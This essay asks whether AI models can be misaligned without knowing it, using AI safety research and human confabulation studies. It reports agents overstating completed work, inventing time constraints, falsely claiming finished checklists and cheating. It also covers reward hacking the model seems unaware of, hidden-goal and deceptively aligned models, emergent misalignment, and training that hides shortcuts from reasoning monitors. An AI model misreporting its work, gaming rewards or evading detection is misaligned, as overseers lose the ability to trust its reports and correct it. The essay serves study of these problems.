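# Whether AI systems can have a dark subconscious: misalignment that a model cannot detect in itself

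## What it means for an AI system to be misaligned without knowing it

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend and would reject. Such a system may detect its misalignment and hide it. It may also give a sincere but false description of its values, without accurate access to what is steering its behaviour. "Dark subconscious" is an informal label for unintended values that steer a system but that the system cannot report. The label implies nothing about whether AI systems are conscious.

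A fairly mundane case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is hiding a failure or has made an error. In Redwood Research's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes giving a small research project to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's language model. The model worked as an agent, with tools for writing and running code without supervision. Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a published paper and try some variations, and told it to be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project and didn't mention the omissions in its final report. On large tasks, the missing parts were typically the harder ones. Yet when Greenblatt asked such agents whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically answered at once that they had not.

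Greenblatt thinks the agent "might know at some level" that it had not finished the work it reported as finished, and leaves open whether that knowledge was available to the character the model presents to users. The agent's quick admission when asked fits this reading, but it fits about as well with the model working out the answer only after the question. A direct question starts a new computation, in which the model reviews the record of its work for omissions, and anyone else with the same record could have reached the same answer. So the admission shows that the information was available, but leaves it uncertain whether the information had any effect while the model was writing its report. Greenblatt attributes the habit of overstating completion mainly to training that rewards work for looking finished, and suspects "subconscious" drives (Greenblatt's quotation marks) more than any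 deliberate plan.

Researchers can measure how often agents overclaim without settling what the agents knew. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count a report as an overclaim when it asserts something that the agent's transcript contradicts, whatever the agent intended. They gave twelve models sets of files to review, all short enough for the model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. In the rest, it disclosed the gap. The team deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so these rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

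Some false reports of this kind have nothing to do with self-knowledge. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to put a dropdown menu on a web page. The agent updated one form, saw the software build without errors and reported that all changes were in place, but separate controls on the same page still used the old text boxes. It may simply have been wrong about the code. It is harder to explain how a system could be wrong about its own motives and dispositions, and doing so requires a rough picture of how it acquires them.

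### How a language model comes to have goals

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units called neurons, with connections running from each layer to the next. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Text enters the network as numbers, each layer transforms them and passes the result on, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They are computed afresh for every input, while the weights stay fixed as people use the model. The weights shape every answer the model gives, including its answers about itself, but the model cannot look them up because they are not part of its input.

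The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deep learning models learn to do tasks from data, whereas ordinary software follows written instructions. Developers set a model's weights through training, not by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, the network reads a very large amount of text and predicts what comes next. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document. Post-training then turns it into a usable product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples they have selected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. Developers can also leave the original weights frozen and train an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. Adapters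 are useful to researchers because they can add a behaviour to a model and later remove it.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic describe what these stages produce in terms of characters. They say that a network that learns to predict human writing has to learn to simulate the people in it, including their beliefs and intentions. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mainly talk to this character. They are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether the network has any agency beyond the characters it simulates. If it does, the Assistant's description of itself could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what the whole system will do.

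No one enters a goal into the model at any point in this process. Developers write documents about how a model should behave, but training has to turn these documents into weights, and it can only reward or correct what the model does on the training examples. Different inner dispositions can produce the same behaviour on those examples and different behaviour elsewhere. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests. The model went on to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, though none of its training examples had been about either. When the researchers trained on the same code but had the user explicitly ask for insecure code, this broad change did not appear. The model was trained on the same outputs in both cases but learned something quite different about what sort of character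 writes them.

Developers therefore have to study a model to find out what they have made. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model's learned strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". Asking the model would be a shortcut.

### What a model can report about itself

A self-report is anything a model says about its own states, motives or behaviour. Most self-reports are not guaranteed to be accurate. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times while adjusting the rhythm, which it had no means of doing. It was most likely imitating the many human accounts of writing poems in its training data.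 This is an example of confabulation, which is a sincere and plausible but false account of why or how one did something.

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspection only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. A self-report can be accurate without being introspective. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it learned to say so in training. The model has not inspected itself, and it would say the same if its architecture were different.

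The two papers disagree about how the state must cause the report. Every language model has a temperature setting, which controls how random its choice of words is. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its own, and at a low setting it answered correctly, reasoning that its recent replies had been consistent and unadventurous. They count this as a minimal case of introspection. Lindsey would not, because the model worked it out from its visible output, as any reader could have done. Lindsey requires the causal path to run inside the network and the model to register the state before putting it into words. If an experimenter stimulates neurons that push a model towards the word "love" as it completes the sentence "I am thinking about", it will say "love". The statement will be true in a way, but the model may not have registered the state before saying the word.

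The wider definition is more convenient for most purposes, as long as we keep a separate term, privileged access, for what Lindsey is looking for, meaning information about a model that the model has and an equally informed outsider lacks. A model without privileged access can still learn about itself by reading its own transcripts, but it has no advantage over anyone else who reads them. Lindsey finds some introspection that meets the stricter test, but also finds that failures "remain the norm".

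### Four models behind one reassuring answer

Suppose developers ask a model whether it would ever act against their intentions, and it answers no. At least four kinds of model could give that answer.

| Model | What it says | What it does | How the statement relates to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | It will act as its developers intend | Acts that way, in untested situations too | True |
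| Knowing liar | The same | Behaves well under oversight and pursues another goal where it expects none | False, and the model represents it as false |
| Sincerely mistaken | The same | Behaves well until some condition brings out the unintended value | False, but the model does not represent it as false |
| No settled value yet | Often the same, though the answer may shift with the wording | Varies with context and with what it later reads or works out | There is nothing definite yet for it to be true or false about |

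Researchers have most carefully defined the case in which a model deceives knowingly. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines a model as deceptively aligned when it has misaligned goals and uses strategic deception to achieve them. Strategic deception means systematically trying to create false beliefs in others to bring about some outcome. One of the paper's examples is a personal assistant that helps its designers whenever they need it, but steals from its users whenever they are not looking and conceals the thefts. To conceal the thefts, such a model has to keep track of the difference between its real goal and the one it professes.

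*The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares a sincerely mistaken model to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. In the months before the invasion, Schulenburg passed on reassurances from Berlin that he probably believed, and he learned of the attack only hours beforehand. The Soviets could have questioned him for weeks without detecting a lie, because he was not lying, but he did not control what Germany did. Yudkowsky suspects that current AI systems have a similar division between the part that converses and the part that writes code or prose. This suspicion is based on personal experience with the models of August 2026 and on how well it seems to fit a later incident, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

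A model counts as sincere in the table if it does not represent its statement as false, even if it has no firm belief that the statement is true. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no evidence with their tools that it had. They compare this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, where the speaker does not care whether the answer is true or false. Such indifference differs from lying, so a method that looks for a represented falsehood may well find nothing.

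The last row of the table covers models whose values may not be settled. Apollo Research noted in 2023 that language models tended to have inconsistent goals that depended strongly on context. *Will misaligned AIs know that they’re misaligned?*, a speculative post, suggests that a model might also come to act differently after long reflection on its values, or after learning how people have treated AI systems. If the outcome of that reflection is still open, a model that says today that it has good values is predicting how its values will turn out. Calling it mistaken would assume that its values are already settled and hidden from it.

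### Unreported, unreportable and unanalysable errors

Hidden errors also differ in who could reveal them. An error is unreported when the model could state it but does not. Greenblatt's agent is an example, since it disclosed its error when asked plainly. Another is probably a variant of Claude that Anthropic trained to have the hidden goal of satisfying the biases of reward models, the auxiliary models that score outputs during training. It tended not to reveal this goal when researchers asked directly, though they could find traces of it in its activations. Unreported errors include both lies and omissions that nobody has asked about.

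An unreportable error is one that the model cannot state. The best-known illustration is harmless and comes from the same research at Anthropic. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, with the carried 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such a guide. A value could likewise be at work in the network but absent from the model's account of itself. The experiment shows that Claude did not report its method, but it does not rule out that other questions or further training would draw it out.

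An error is unanalysable when neither the model nor any available outside method can find it. Any example has to be hypothetical, because confirming a real one would mean finding it. For instance, a password might activate a loyalty that the model is unaware of beforehand, in a case where no auditor guesses the password and existing tools can't detect the mechanism. Current tools could miss such an error. Anthropic said in March 2025 that its interpretability method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand what it did capture on prompts of a few dozen words.

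These grades depend on the methods available. A model may report an error that seemed unreportable when someone asks a better question, and better tools can reveal one that seemed unanalysable. So if nobody has found an error, it is risky to conclude that nobody could.

### Unknowing misalignment as a failure of prediction

*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* defines unknowing misalignment without referring to a subconscious. Under this definition, AIs are unknowingly misaligned if they are less confident than their human overseers that they will behave egregiously in future, and less confident about which goals would characterise that behaviour. The post's example is a helpful assistant that would try to take over once people had handed AI safety research to it. The assistant does not foresee this, but its overseers do because they have watched how it behaves when given simulated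 opportunities to take over.

In this sense, a model knows its alignment if it can predict its own behavior. The post draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that an entity has goals and knowledge if describing it in those terms is a good way to predict what it does. This doesn't require inner experience, and a model can be unaware of its misalignment for ordinary reasons. It may fail to anticipate a situation, or be unable to tell what it would do there without being in it. For example, if developers had removed stories of AI takeover from its training data, the idea of taking over might not occur to it until an obvious opportunity came up.

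The post counts an AI as misaligned only if it acts in a reasonably coherent, goal-directed way across contexts and behaves egregiously in some of them. Skipping the hard part of a research project would hardly qualify. But the definition's central comparison, whether the model or its overseers are better at predicting a tendency, applies just as well to any unintended tendency, including less serious ones.

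Because the definition is comparative, it excludes errors that nobody has found. If the overseers are as ignorant as the model, the model is no less confident than they are. A system could also become unknowingly misaligned without changing, when its overseers discover something about it. That is a little odd as a description of the system, but the definition identifies the situation in which outside evidence should overrule what the model says. Asking the model would not help in that situation, and a lie detector might not either, because, as the post points out, a model could say that it expects to behave well without triggering the detector.

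The definition also suggests a test. Researchers can ask a model what it would do in a given situation, ask people who have studied the model the same question, then put the model in the situation and see whose prediction was closer. According to the post, a misaligned AI is unlikely to predict its own behaviour less accurately than its overseers by default, but researchers can make the comparison for particular behaviours in existing models.

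## Human self-deception and what carries over to machines

Psychologists began running a version of this test on people in the 1970s. They ask a person what influenced a choice, ask outsiders who know only the situation to guess, and check both answers against an experiment that shows what influenced it. If the person's answer is no more accurate than the outsiders' guesses, it probably did not come from introspection.

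### Misreporting the causes of a choice

Researchers still argue over the sceptical case made in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

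In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the average rate of the expected answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that this was probably true, but their reports matched the real effect poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably affected.

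Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by applying theories they already hold about the causes of behaviour. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may just be giving the usual reason for enjoying parties. Such explanations are right when the usual reason is also the real one. If so, outsiders should make the same mistakes as participants. People who had only read descriptions of the experiments did make predictions very similar to the participants' mistaken reports.

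The stocking result looks weaker given how the shoppers might have chosen. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) develop an argument from Smith and Miller's 1978 reply to the original paper. Suppose a shopper inspects the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair if it seems no worse than the one before. Because the stockings are identical, this shopper ends up with the right-most pair. Position determined which pair came last, but the shopper was choosing by quality and would be correct to say so. The interviewers didn't ask whether people had compared the pairs one after another, which they would have needed to do to catch an error. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) draws a similar distinction between knowing how one reached a decision and knowing what caused the process. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid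 looking foolish, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged.

The replies defend a narrower claim than the original. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson limited the claim to responses that unconscious processes produce, and accepted that people have privileged access to the causes when conscious thought produces the response. Sher and Winkielman (2014), answering Newell and Shanks, agree that the evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness behind it. They still argue that the mind's structure makes gaps likely between what it does and what people can report. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how common the gaps are.

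The claim that people do no better than outsiders has held up less well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. So participants knew something about their own preferences that observers did not infer from their choices.

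The conditions favoured self-knowledge. Every attribute that could matter was on a list, and few were ones a person would be ashamed to care about. In the studies of homes, about half the participants relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

The argument about stockings is hard to settle because nobody knows exactly why each shopper picked a particular pair. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked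 why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps on the spot, and no more than 26% when later reports of having noticed something are included. Swaps between faces that looked less alike were no easier to spot.

The researchers call this choice blindness. Most participants who missed a swap went on to give reasons, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been behind the original choice. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them no different in emotion, detail or confidence from explanations of real choices. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared 391 explanations from a further 80 participants by word frequency and by a statistical measure of meaning, and also found very few differences. A confabulated reason can therefore look just like a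 real one, at least for quick choices with little at stake. This does not show that people confabulate whenever they explain themselves, since they may give true reasons when they have them and fill in plausible ones only when they don't.

Neuroscientists have an even clearer case, in which they know the true reason for a choice never reached the part of the brain that was talking. Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. Each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half does the talking. *The Integrated Mind* (1978), by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, describes a test of one such patient, P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. He then chose from a set of pictures, picking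 a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

His left hand had chosen the shovel to go with the snow, which his speaking hemisphere had not seen. That hemisphere saw the choice and came up with a reason for it, apparently without any sense of guessing. Gazzaniga later called this capacity of the left hemisphere "the interpreter". Split-brain patients are few, and most had unhealthy brains for years before surgery, so it is unclear how much of ordinary self-explanation works this way. But the case of P.S. shows that a person can explain an action fluently and sincerely with no information about its cause.

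### Why people might be wrong about themselves

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that this kind of interpretation is how people always learn their own attitudes. We work out what other people believe and intend by interpreting what they say and do, and he holds that we turn the same faculty on ourselves. In our own case we can also draw on inner speech, mental images and feelings, but these need interpreting too. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Carruthers points out that people's errors about themselves parallel their errors about others, as one would expect if a single faculty produced both.

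Opponents such as Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but say that people also sometimes know their thoughts directly. This is a serious objection, because no number of confabulation experiments can show that direct access never occurs. Carruthers can answer that people who confabulate also feel as if they have direct access, so the feeling is poor evidence of it. The results of Morris and colleagues don't settle the dispute. Their participants may have done better than the observers because they had direct access to their preferences, or because they interpreted feelings and inner speech that the observers could not perceive.

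In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a falsehood doesn't have to keep track of both the truth and a lie, has no lie to be nervous about, and can plead an honest mistake to avoid punishment if caught. Self-deception in this sense can work through biased attention, such as looking for flattering evidence and stopping when one has enough, so it doesn't require a person to believe the truth and the falsehood at once.

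The theory works only if liars are caught fairly often, and in experiments people are bad at catching them. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If lies mostly succeed, there is little selection pressure to replace them with false beliefs, which also mislead the person who holds them. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these experiments mostly involve strangers with little at stake and no chance to ask questions, whereas our ancestors lived among people who knew them well. There is also some direct evidence that belief helps persuasion. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele told some participants that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on a test. These participants became more overconfident in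 private, and the researchers also found that raising people's confidence made them more persuasive. So an incentive can shift what people believe about themselves within a single session, but it is much harder to test whether this tendency evolved because it helps people persuade others.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people make large mistakes not only about their motives but also about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect patiently. Many people think, for instance, that they see a wide area clearly at any one moment. But if they look straight ahead while someone slowly brings a playing card in from the side, they are usually surprised by how close to the centre it must come before they can identify it. In his *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, Schwitzgebel suggests that introspection may be unable to settle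 whether we have faint background experiences, since attending to them would bring them out of the background. These arguments are a good reason not to trust a report just because it feels certain. They count less against reports that researchers can check, like those about homes and films.

### Ignorance, self-deception and repression

A person can therefore be wrong about a motive without wanting to be. Nisbett and Wilson designed most of their studies so that participants' self-esteem would not be at stake, and a shopper gains little by believing that an item's position had no effect on their choice. Such a person simply lacks access to the cause of their behavior and gives a plausible theory instead. In motivated self-deception, a wish or an advantage helps produce the false belief, so the error should shrink if the motive goes away.

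In practice, it can be hard to tell self-deception from an honest mistake. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments in which Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. Participants persistently denied that the others had influenced them. They may have been protecting their image of themselves as helpful people. But outsiders who had only heard descriptions of the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference, which suggests that the participants may simply have shared a common, mistaken theory.

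Freud's idea of repression is a stronger claim than either. He held that the mind actively keeps a thought out of consciousness because it is painful, and that the thought still produces effects such as dreams and symptoms. To keep the thought out, some part of the mind, a censor, has to recognise it. Jean-Paul Sartre objected that the censor must then know exactly what it claims not to know. The results of the experiments with stockings, faces and split-brain patients can be explained without a censor.

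### Which parts of the analogy hold for a language model

The confabulation experiments carry over best to machines. Confabulation requires only that one process produces a behaviour and another, shaped by different influences, explains it. A language model can meet these conditions without emotions, an evolutionary history, or a unified self that hides the truth from itself. Claude's account of how it adds numbers already fits this pattern. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation may suit models better than people, since a model learns its theories about motives largely from human writing. If so, a model should describe its motives accurately when they are the ones people would expect an AI assistant to have, and inaccurately when training has produced unusual ones.

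Carruthers' theory transfers fairly easily too. A network that has learned to infer what the characters in a text believe and want could apply the same skill to the Assistant character. Its self-report would then be an inference about that character, and might miss any value that had not yet shown in what the Assistant said or did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tests models for a more demanding ability, inspecting their own internal states, and notes that inferential introspection is easier to achieve.

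The split-brain comparison is looser, because surgeons had cut the route by which information about the snow would have reached P.S.'s speech. Nobody has made such a cut in a language model, and the layers that produce its words can use much of what the earlier layers computed. If the model still can't report a value, that is more likely because training never taught it to connect the value to its descriptions of itself. Further training might make that connection, whereas P.S. could not have learned to compensate for the missing fibres as easily.

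People can also be wrong about the reasons for a choice and still know their own values. Someone who is wrong about why they picked a pair of stockings may still know that they wanted good ones. Misalignment concerns lasting goals and tendencies, and the closest human experiment is by Morris and colleagues, in which people did rather well. But their advantage may have come partly from feelings and inner speech, and a model may have no private evidence of that kind, so human accuracy is weak evidence that models know their own values.

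Repression carries over least well, because it depends on a painful thought and an active effort to avoid it. Developers could produce something that looks similar by penalising a model for admitting to a bad motive without removing the motive. The model would not need to feel distress, and the result might be closer to an ordinary lie. Some writers do speak of an "AI unconscious" in a psychoanalytic sense. In *The Subject of Emergent Misalignment in Superintelligence*, for example, Imran, Lulla and Sappington (2025) infer one from behaviour such as hallucination and reward hacking.

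The theory of von Hippel and Trivers depends on selection, but not necessarily on genes. Training also selects for what earns a reward, so it could favour sincere error if it penalised only the lies that developers detect. Language models don't blush or stammer, but developers can look for signs of lying in their activations. The objection that self-deception harms people because they act on their false beliefs may also be weaker for models. A model might lose very little by describing itself wrongly, as long as the description does not guide what it does.

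## How training can install a motive and leave it out of the model's self-description

Developers largely use separate examples to train what a language model does and what it says about itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the second kind of training, which Reflection used so that its language model, Beam, would keep its identity as a helpful AI assistant. The company first fine-tuned Beam on handwritten and synthetic examples of that identity. Half used Beam's usual system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and half used a generic one. The company then used reinforcement learning, in which a judge scored Beam's answers to ordinary questions about its identity and to questions meant to talk it into a different one.

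The judge rewards Beam's answers about itself when they fit the identity Reflection chose, so those answers would score just as well if Beam had picked up a bad habit while learning to write code. There is nothing sinister about training a model this way, since it has to learn what it is from somewhere.

### Two loss terms over shared weights

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on its training examples, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. In simplified form, the total loss is

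T(w) = A(w) + k · S(w)

Here w is the model's weights, A(w) is the average penalty for what the model does when it works on tasks, S(w) is the average penalty for what it says when someone asks about it, and k sets how much S(w) counts. In practice developers often train on the two terms in turn, and in reinforcement learning they raise a reward instead of lowering a loss, but neither difference affects the argument much.

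Each question in S comes with a target answer. A common penalty is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the target answer. The penalty is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Developers choose the target based on the model they want, so it doesn't depend on the weights. S therefore measures how well the model's self-description matches the developers' intentions, and neither term measures whether the description is true.

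Suppose that graders give higher marks to coding reports that leave out failed tests, so the model minimizes its loss on coding tasks by leaving them out. Suppose the model is also trained to answer yes to "Do you report failed tests?" One network can learn both behaviors because coding tasks and questions about the model are very different inputs. The model then reaches the lowest possible total loss while describing itself falsely, and more training of the same kind will not correct the description.

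The two terms will agree if graders reward exactly the behaviour that the target answers describe. They may also agree for a while because both act on the same weights. If the network answers questions about its reports by using the internal features that shape those reports, then learning to leave out failures will also make its answers disclose the omissions. S penalises that disclosure. Training can remove the penalty by changing the features, which would bring the failures back into the reports and raise A, or by making the answers stop depending on the features, which leaves A unchanged. In this simplified picture, the second change gives a lower total loss, so a model could start out with some self-knowledge and lose it because its developers trained it to describe itself as they hoped it would be.

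A more dependable way to make the terms agree is to add a third, M(w), for the mismatch between what the model predicts it would do and what it does. The predictions and the behaviour both depend on the weights, so M measures whether the model's description of itself is true. A reader of *RL creates split personas*, an August 2026 post about reinforcement learning, proposed two versions of this training. Developers could train the model's predictions to match its behaviour, which would leave it misaligned but accurate about its misalignment. Or they could train its behaviour to match its predictions, which are usually more flattering. Someone replied that they doubted such training in toy settings would carry over to very different ones. Developers also can't compute M for a situation they haven't thought to test.

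Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted by another reader of *RL creates split personas*, describes training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large set of real reward hacks. These are ways of scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. The model learned to do whatever it believed would earn a high reward, even if this was harmful or deceptive, but it appeared aligned where nothing suggested a reward or a grader. According to Anthropic, it "does not appear to be introspectively aware of its reward-hacking tendencies". This is fairly direct evidence that training can install a tendency without adding it to the model's self-description. It is less clear whether the model was unable to report the tendency, since a model that knew about it and did not disclose it might look much the same.

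### How a test for lying favours sincere error

A lie detector that looks for statements a model represents as false will mostly miss false self-descriptions that the model believes.

In an invented example, 1,000 models all say they are aligned. Of these, 900 are telling the truth, 60 are lying and 40 are sincerely wrong. A lie detector flags 90% of the liars and 5% of the other models, and the developers discard every model it flags.

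| Kind of model | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 900 | 855 |
| Knowing liar | 60 | 6 |
| Sincerely wrong | 40 | 38 |
| All models | 1,000 | 899 |

The test cuts the share of models that are misaligned from 10% to about 5%. But 38 of the 44 misaligned models that pass are sincerely wrong, so the sincerely wrong share of misaligned models rises from 40% to 86%. A second detector with the same error rates, but independent mistakes, would leave about 36 sincerely wrong models and fewer than one liar. The numbers are made up, but the share of sincere errors rises whenever a detector catches a larger share of liars than of sincerely wrong models.

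Discarding models does not create new sincere errors, and in the example the number of these errors falls slightly. Training a model against the detector could create them. If the model gets less reward for flagged answers, training will reinforce whatever change stops the flags. The model might drop the bad goal or admit to it. It might also learn to lie in a way that the detector misses, or stop representing its denial as false. The outcome probably depends on which change is easiest to reach from the model's current weights. The evolutionary theory of self-deception describes a similar pressure on people.

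Some lying models are easy to catch without a detector. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, describes models that Anthropic trained in coding environments where they could cheat. When a user asked about its goals, such a model would sometimes write in its chain of thought (the text it produces before answering) that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that people would not be happy with this, then tell the user that its goal was to be a helpful, harmless assistant. If developers read the reasoning and discard only models like this, they apply the same kind of filter as in the example.

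### Apparent-success-seeking

Apparent-success-seeking, as Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research calls it, is the leading candidate in real systems for a motive that models do not describe. A model with this tendency tries to look as though it has done well on many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt doubts that a single coherent goal explains the tendency, and suspects "subconscious" drives that are more like a jumble of motivations and rules of thumb that happened to score well in training, combined with motivated reasoning and confabulation. For instance, when a task is hard to grade, graders may often miss a skipped step but notice a failed one, so a model scores better by skipping the hard step and not mentioning it.

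Greenblatt saw more of this when trying to stop agents from leaving work unfinished. He made the agent call in a second AI to review its work, but when the reviewer pointed out a missing part, the agent would cite time constraints that did not exist. He also required the agent to write that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, and it sometimes wrote this when it had not. In a separate project, several agents worked in parallel on improving a score, and one of them cheated blatantly. Greenblatt asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. It did not clearly flag the cheating, but confirmed it immediately when he asked.

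Quick admissions like this one are about the work itself and reveal little about whether a model can report why it behaved as it did. When Greenblatt questioned the agent about the false time constraints, it said it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this little weight, because the model probably can't introspect well enough for its answer to be much more informative than another AI's reading of the same transcript. The model may therefore be unable to report the motive behind its omissions, even though it can report the omissions themselves.

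The separation between the two training signals may explain why models admit to cheating so readily. A reader of *RL creates split personas* noticed that models in the middle of cheating answer honestly when asked whether they are doing what they should be doing. Someone suggested in reply that this question looks nothing like the environments where cheating was rewarded, so the training that taught the model to cheat never taught it to deny cheating. The same person guessed that a model trained to admit bad behaviour would sometimes confess falsely. If that is right, even an accurate admission is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

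Another, more mundane explanation is that the models lack skill. A reader of the Redwood Research essay asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately, and Greenblatt accepts that many of the examples are unclear on this point. The tasks were long and often vague, and a model may not notice that it has relaxed a constraint or built a flawed dataset. Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation when the model identifies the problem as soon as someone asks, although a flaw is easier to find after a hint.

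The direction of the errors is better evidence for a motive. Greenblatt almost never sees a model say that it may have done a bad job, whereas a model that was just poor at judging its work should also underrate it fairly often. This isn't conclusive either, because a model could have learned a confident tone without being motivated to appear successful. The evidence also comes mostly from one person's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that this exact behaviour would greatly diminish within a year, but thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks that even experts find hard to check.

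### How training can reward false reasons and silence

*RL creates split personas* suggests how a model could learn the motivated reasoning that Greenblatt mentions. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen things that a model sometimes does. A well-aligned model almost never writes that it is about to do something bad, so training has little chance to reinforce such statements. The model is more likely to write that the user really wants it to take a shortcut, or that it is working in a simulation where the shortcut does no harm. If this reasoning leads it to take the shortcut and the shortcut earns a reward, training strengthens both the excuse and the act.

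The reward is the same whether or not the excuse is true. An excuse that fits many situations is especially useful. For example, the post raises the possibility that a model in a complex enough environment would never believe it is dealing with the real world. It also suggests that stronger training in good character could produce more motivated reasoning, because openly bad statements would become even rarer. The post presents these ideas as a way of thinking about the problem and reports no new experiments.

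An accident at Google shows how penalising a model's words can change them without improving its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures here come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate,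 which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

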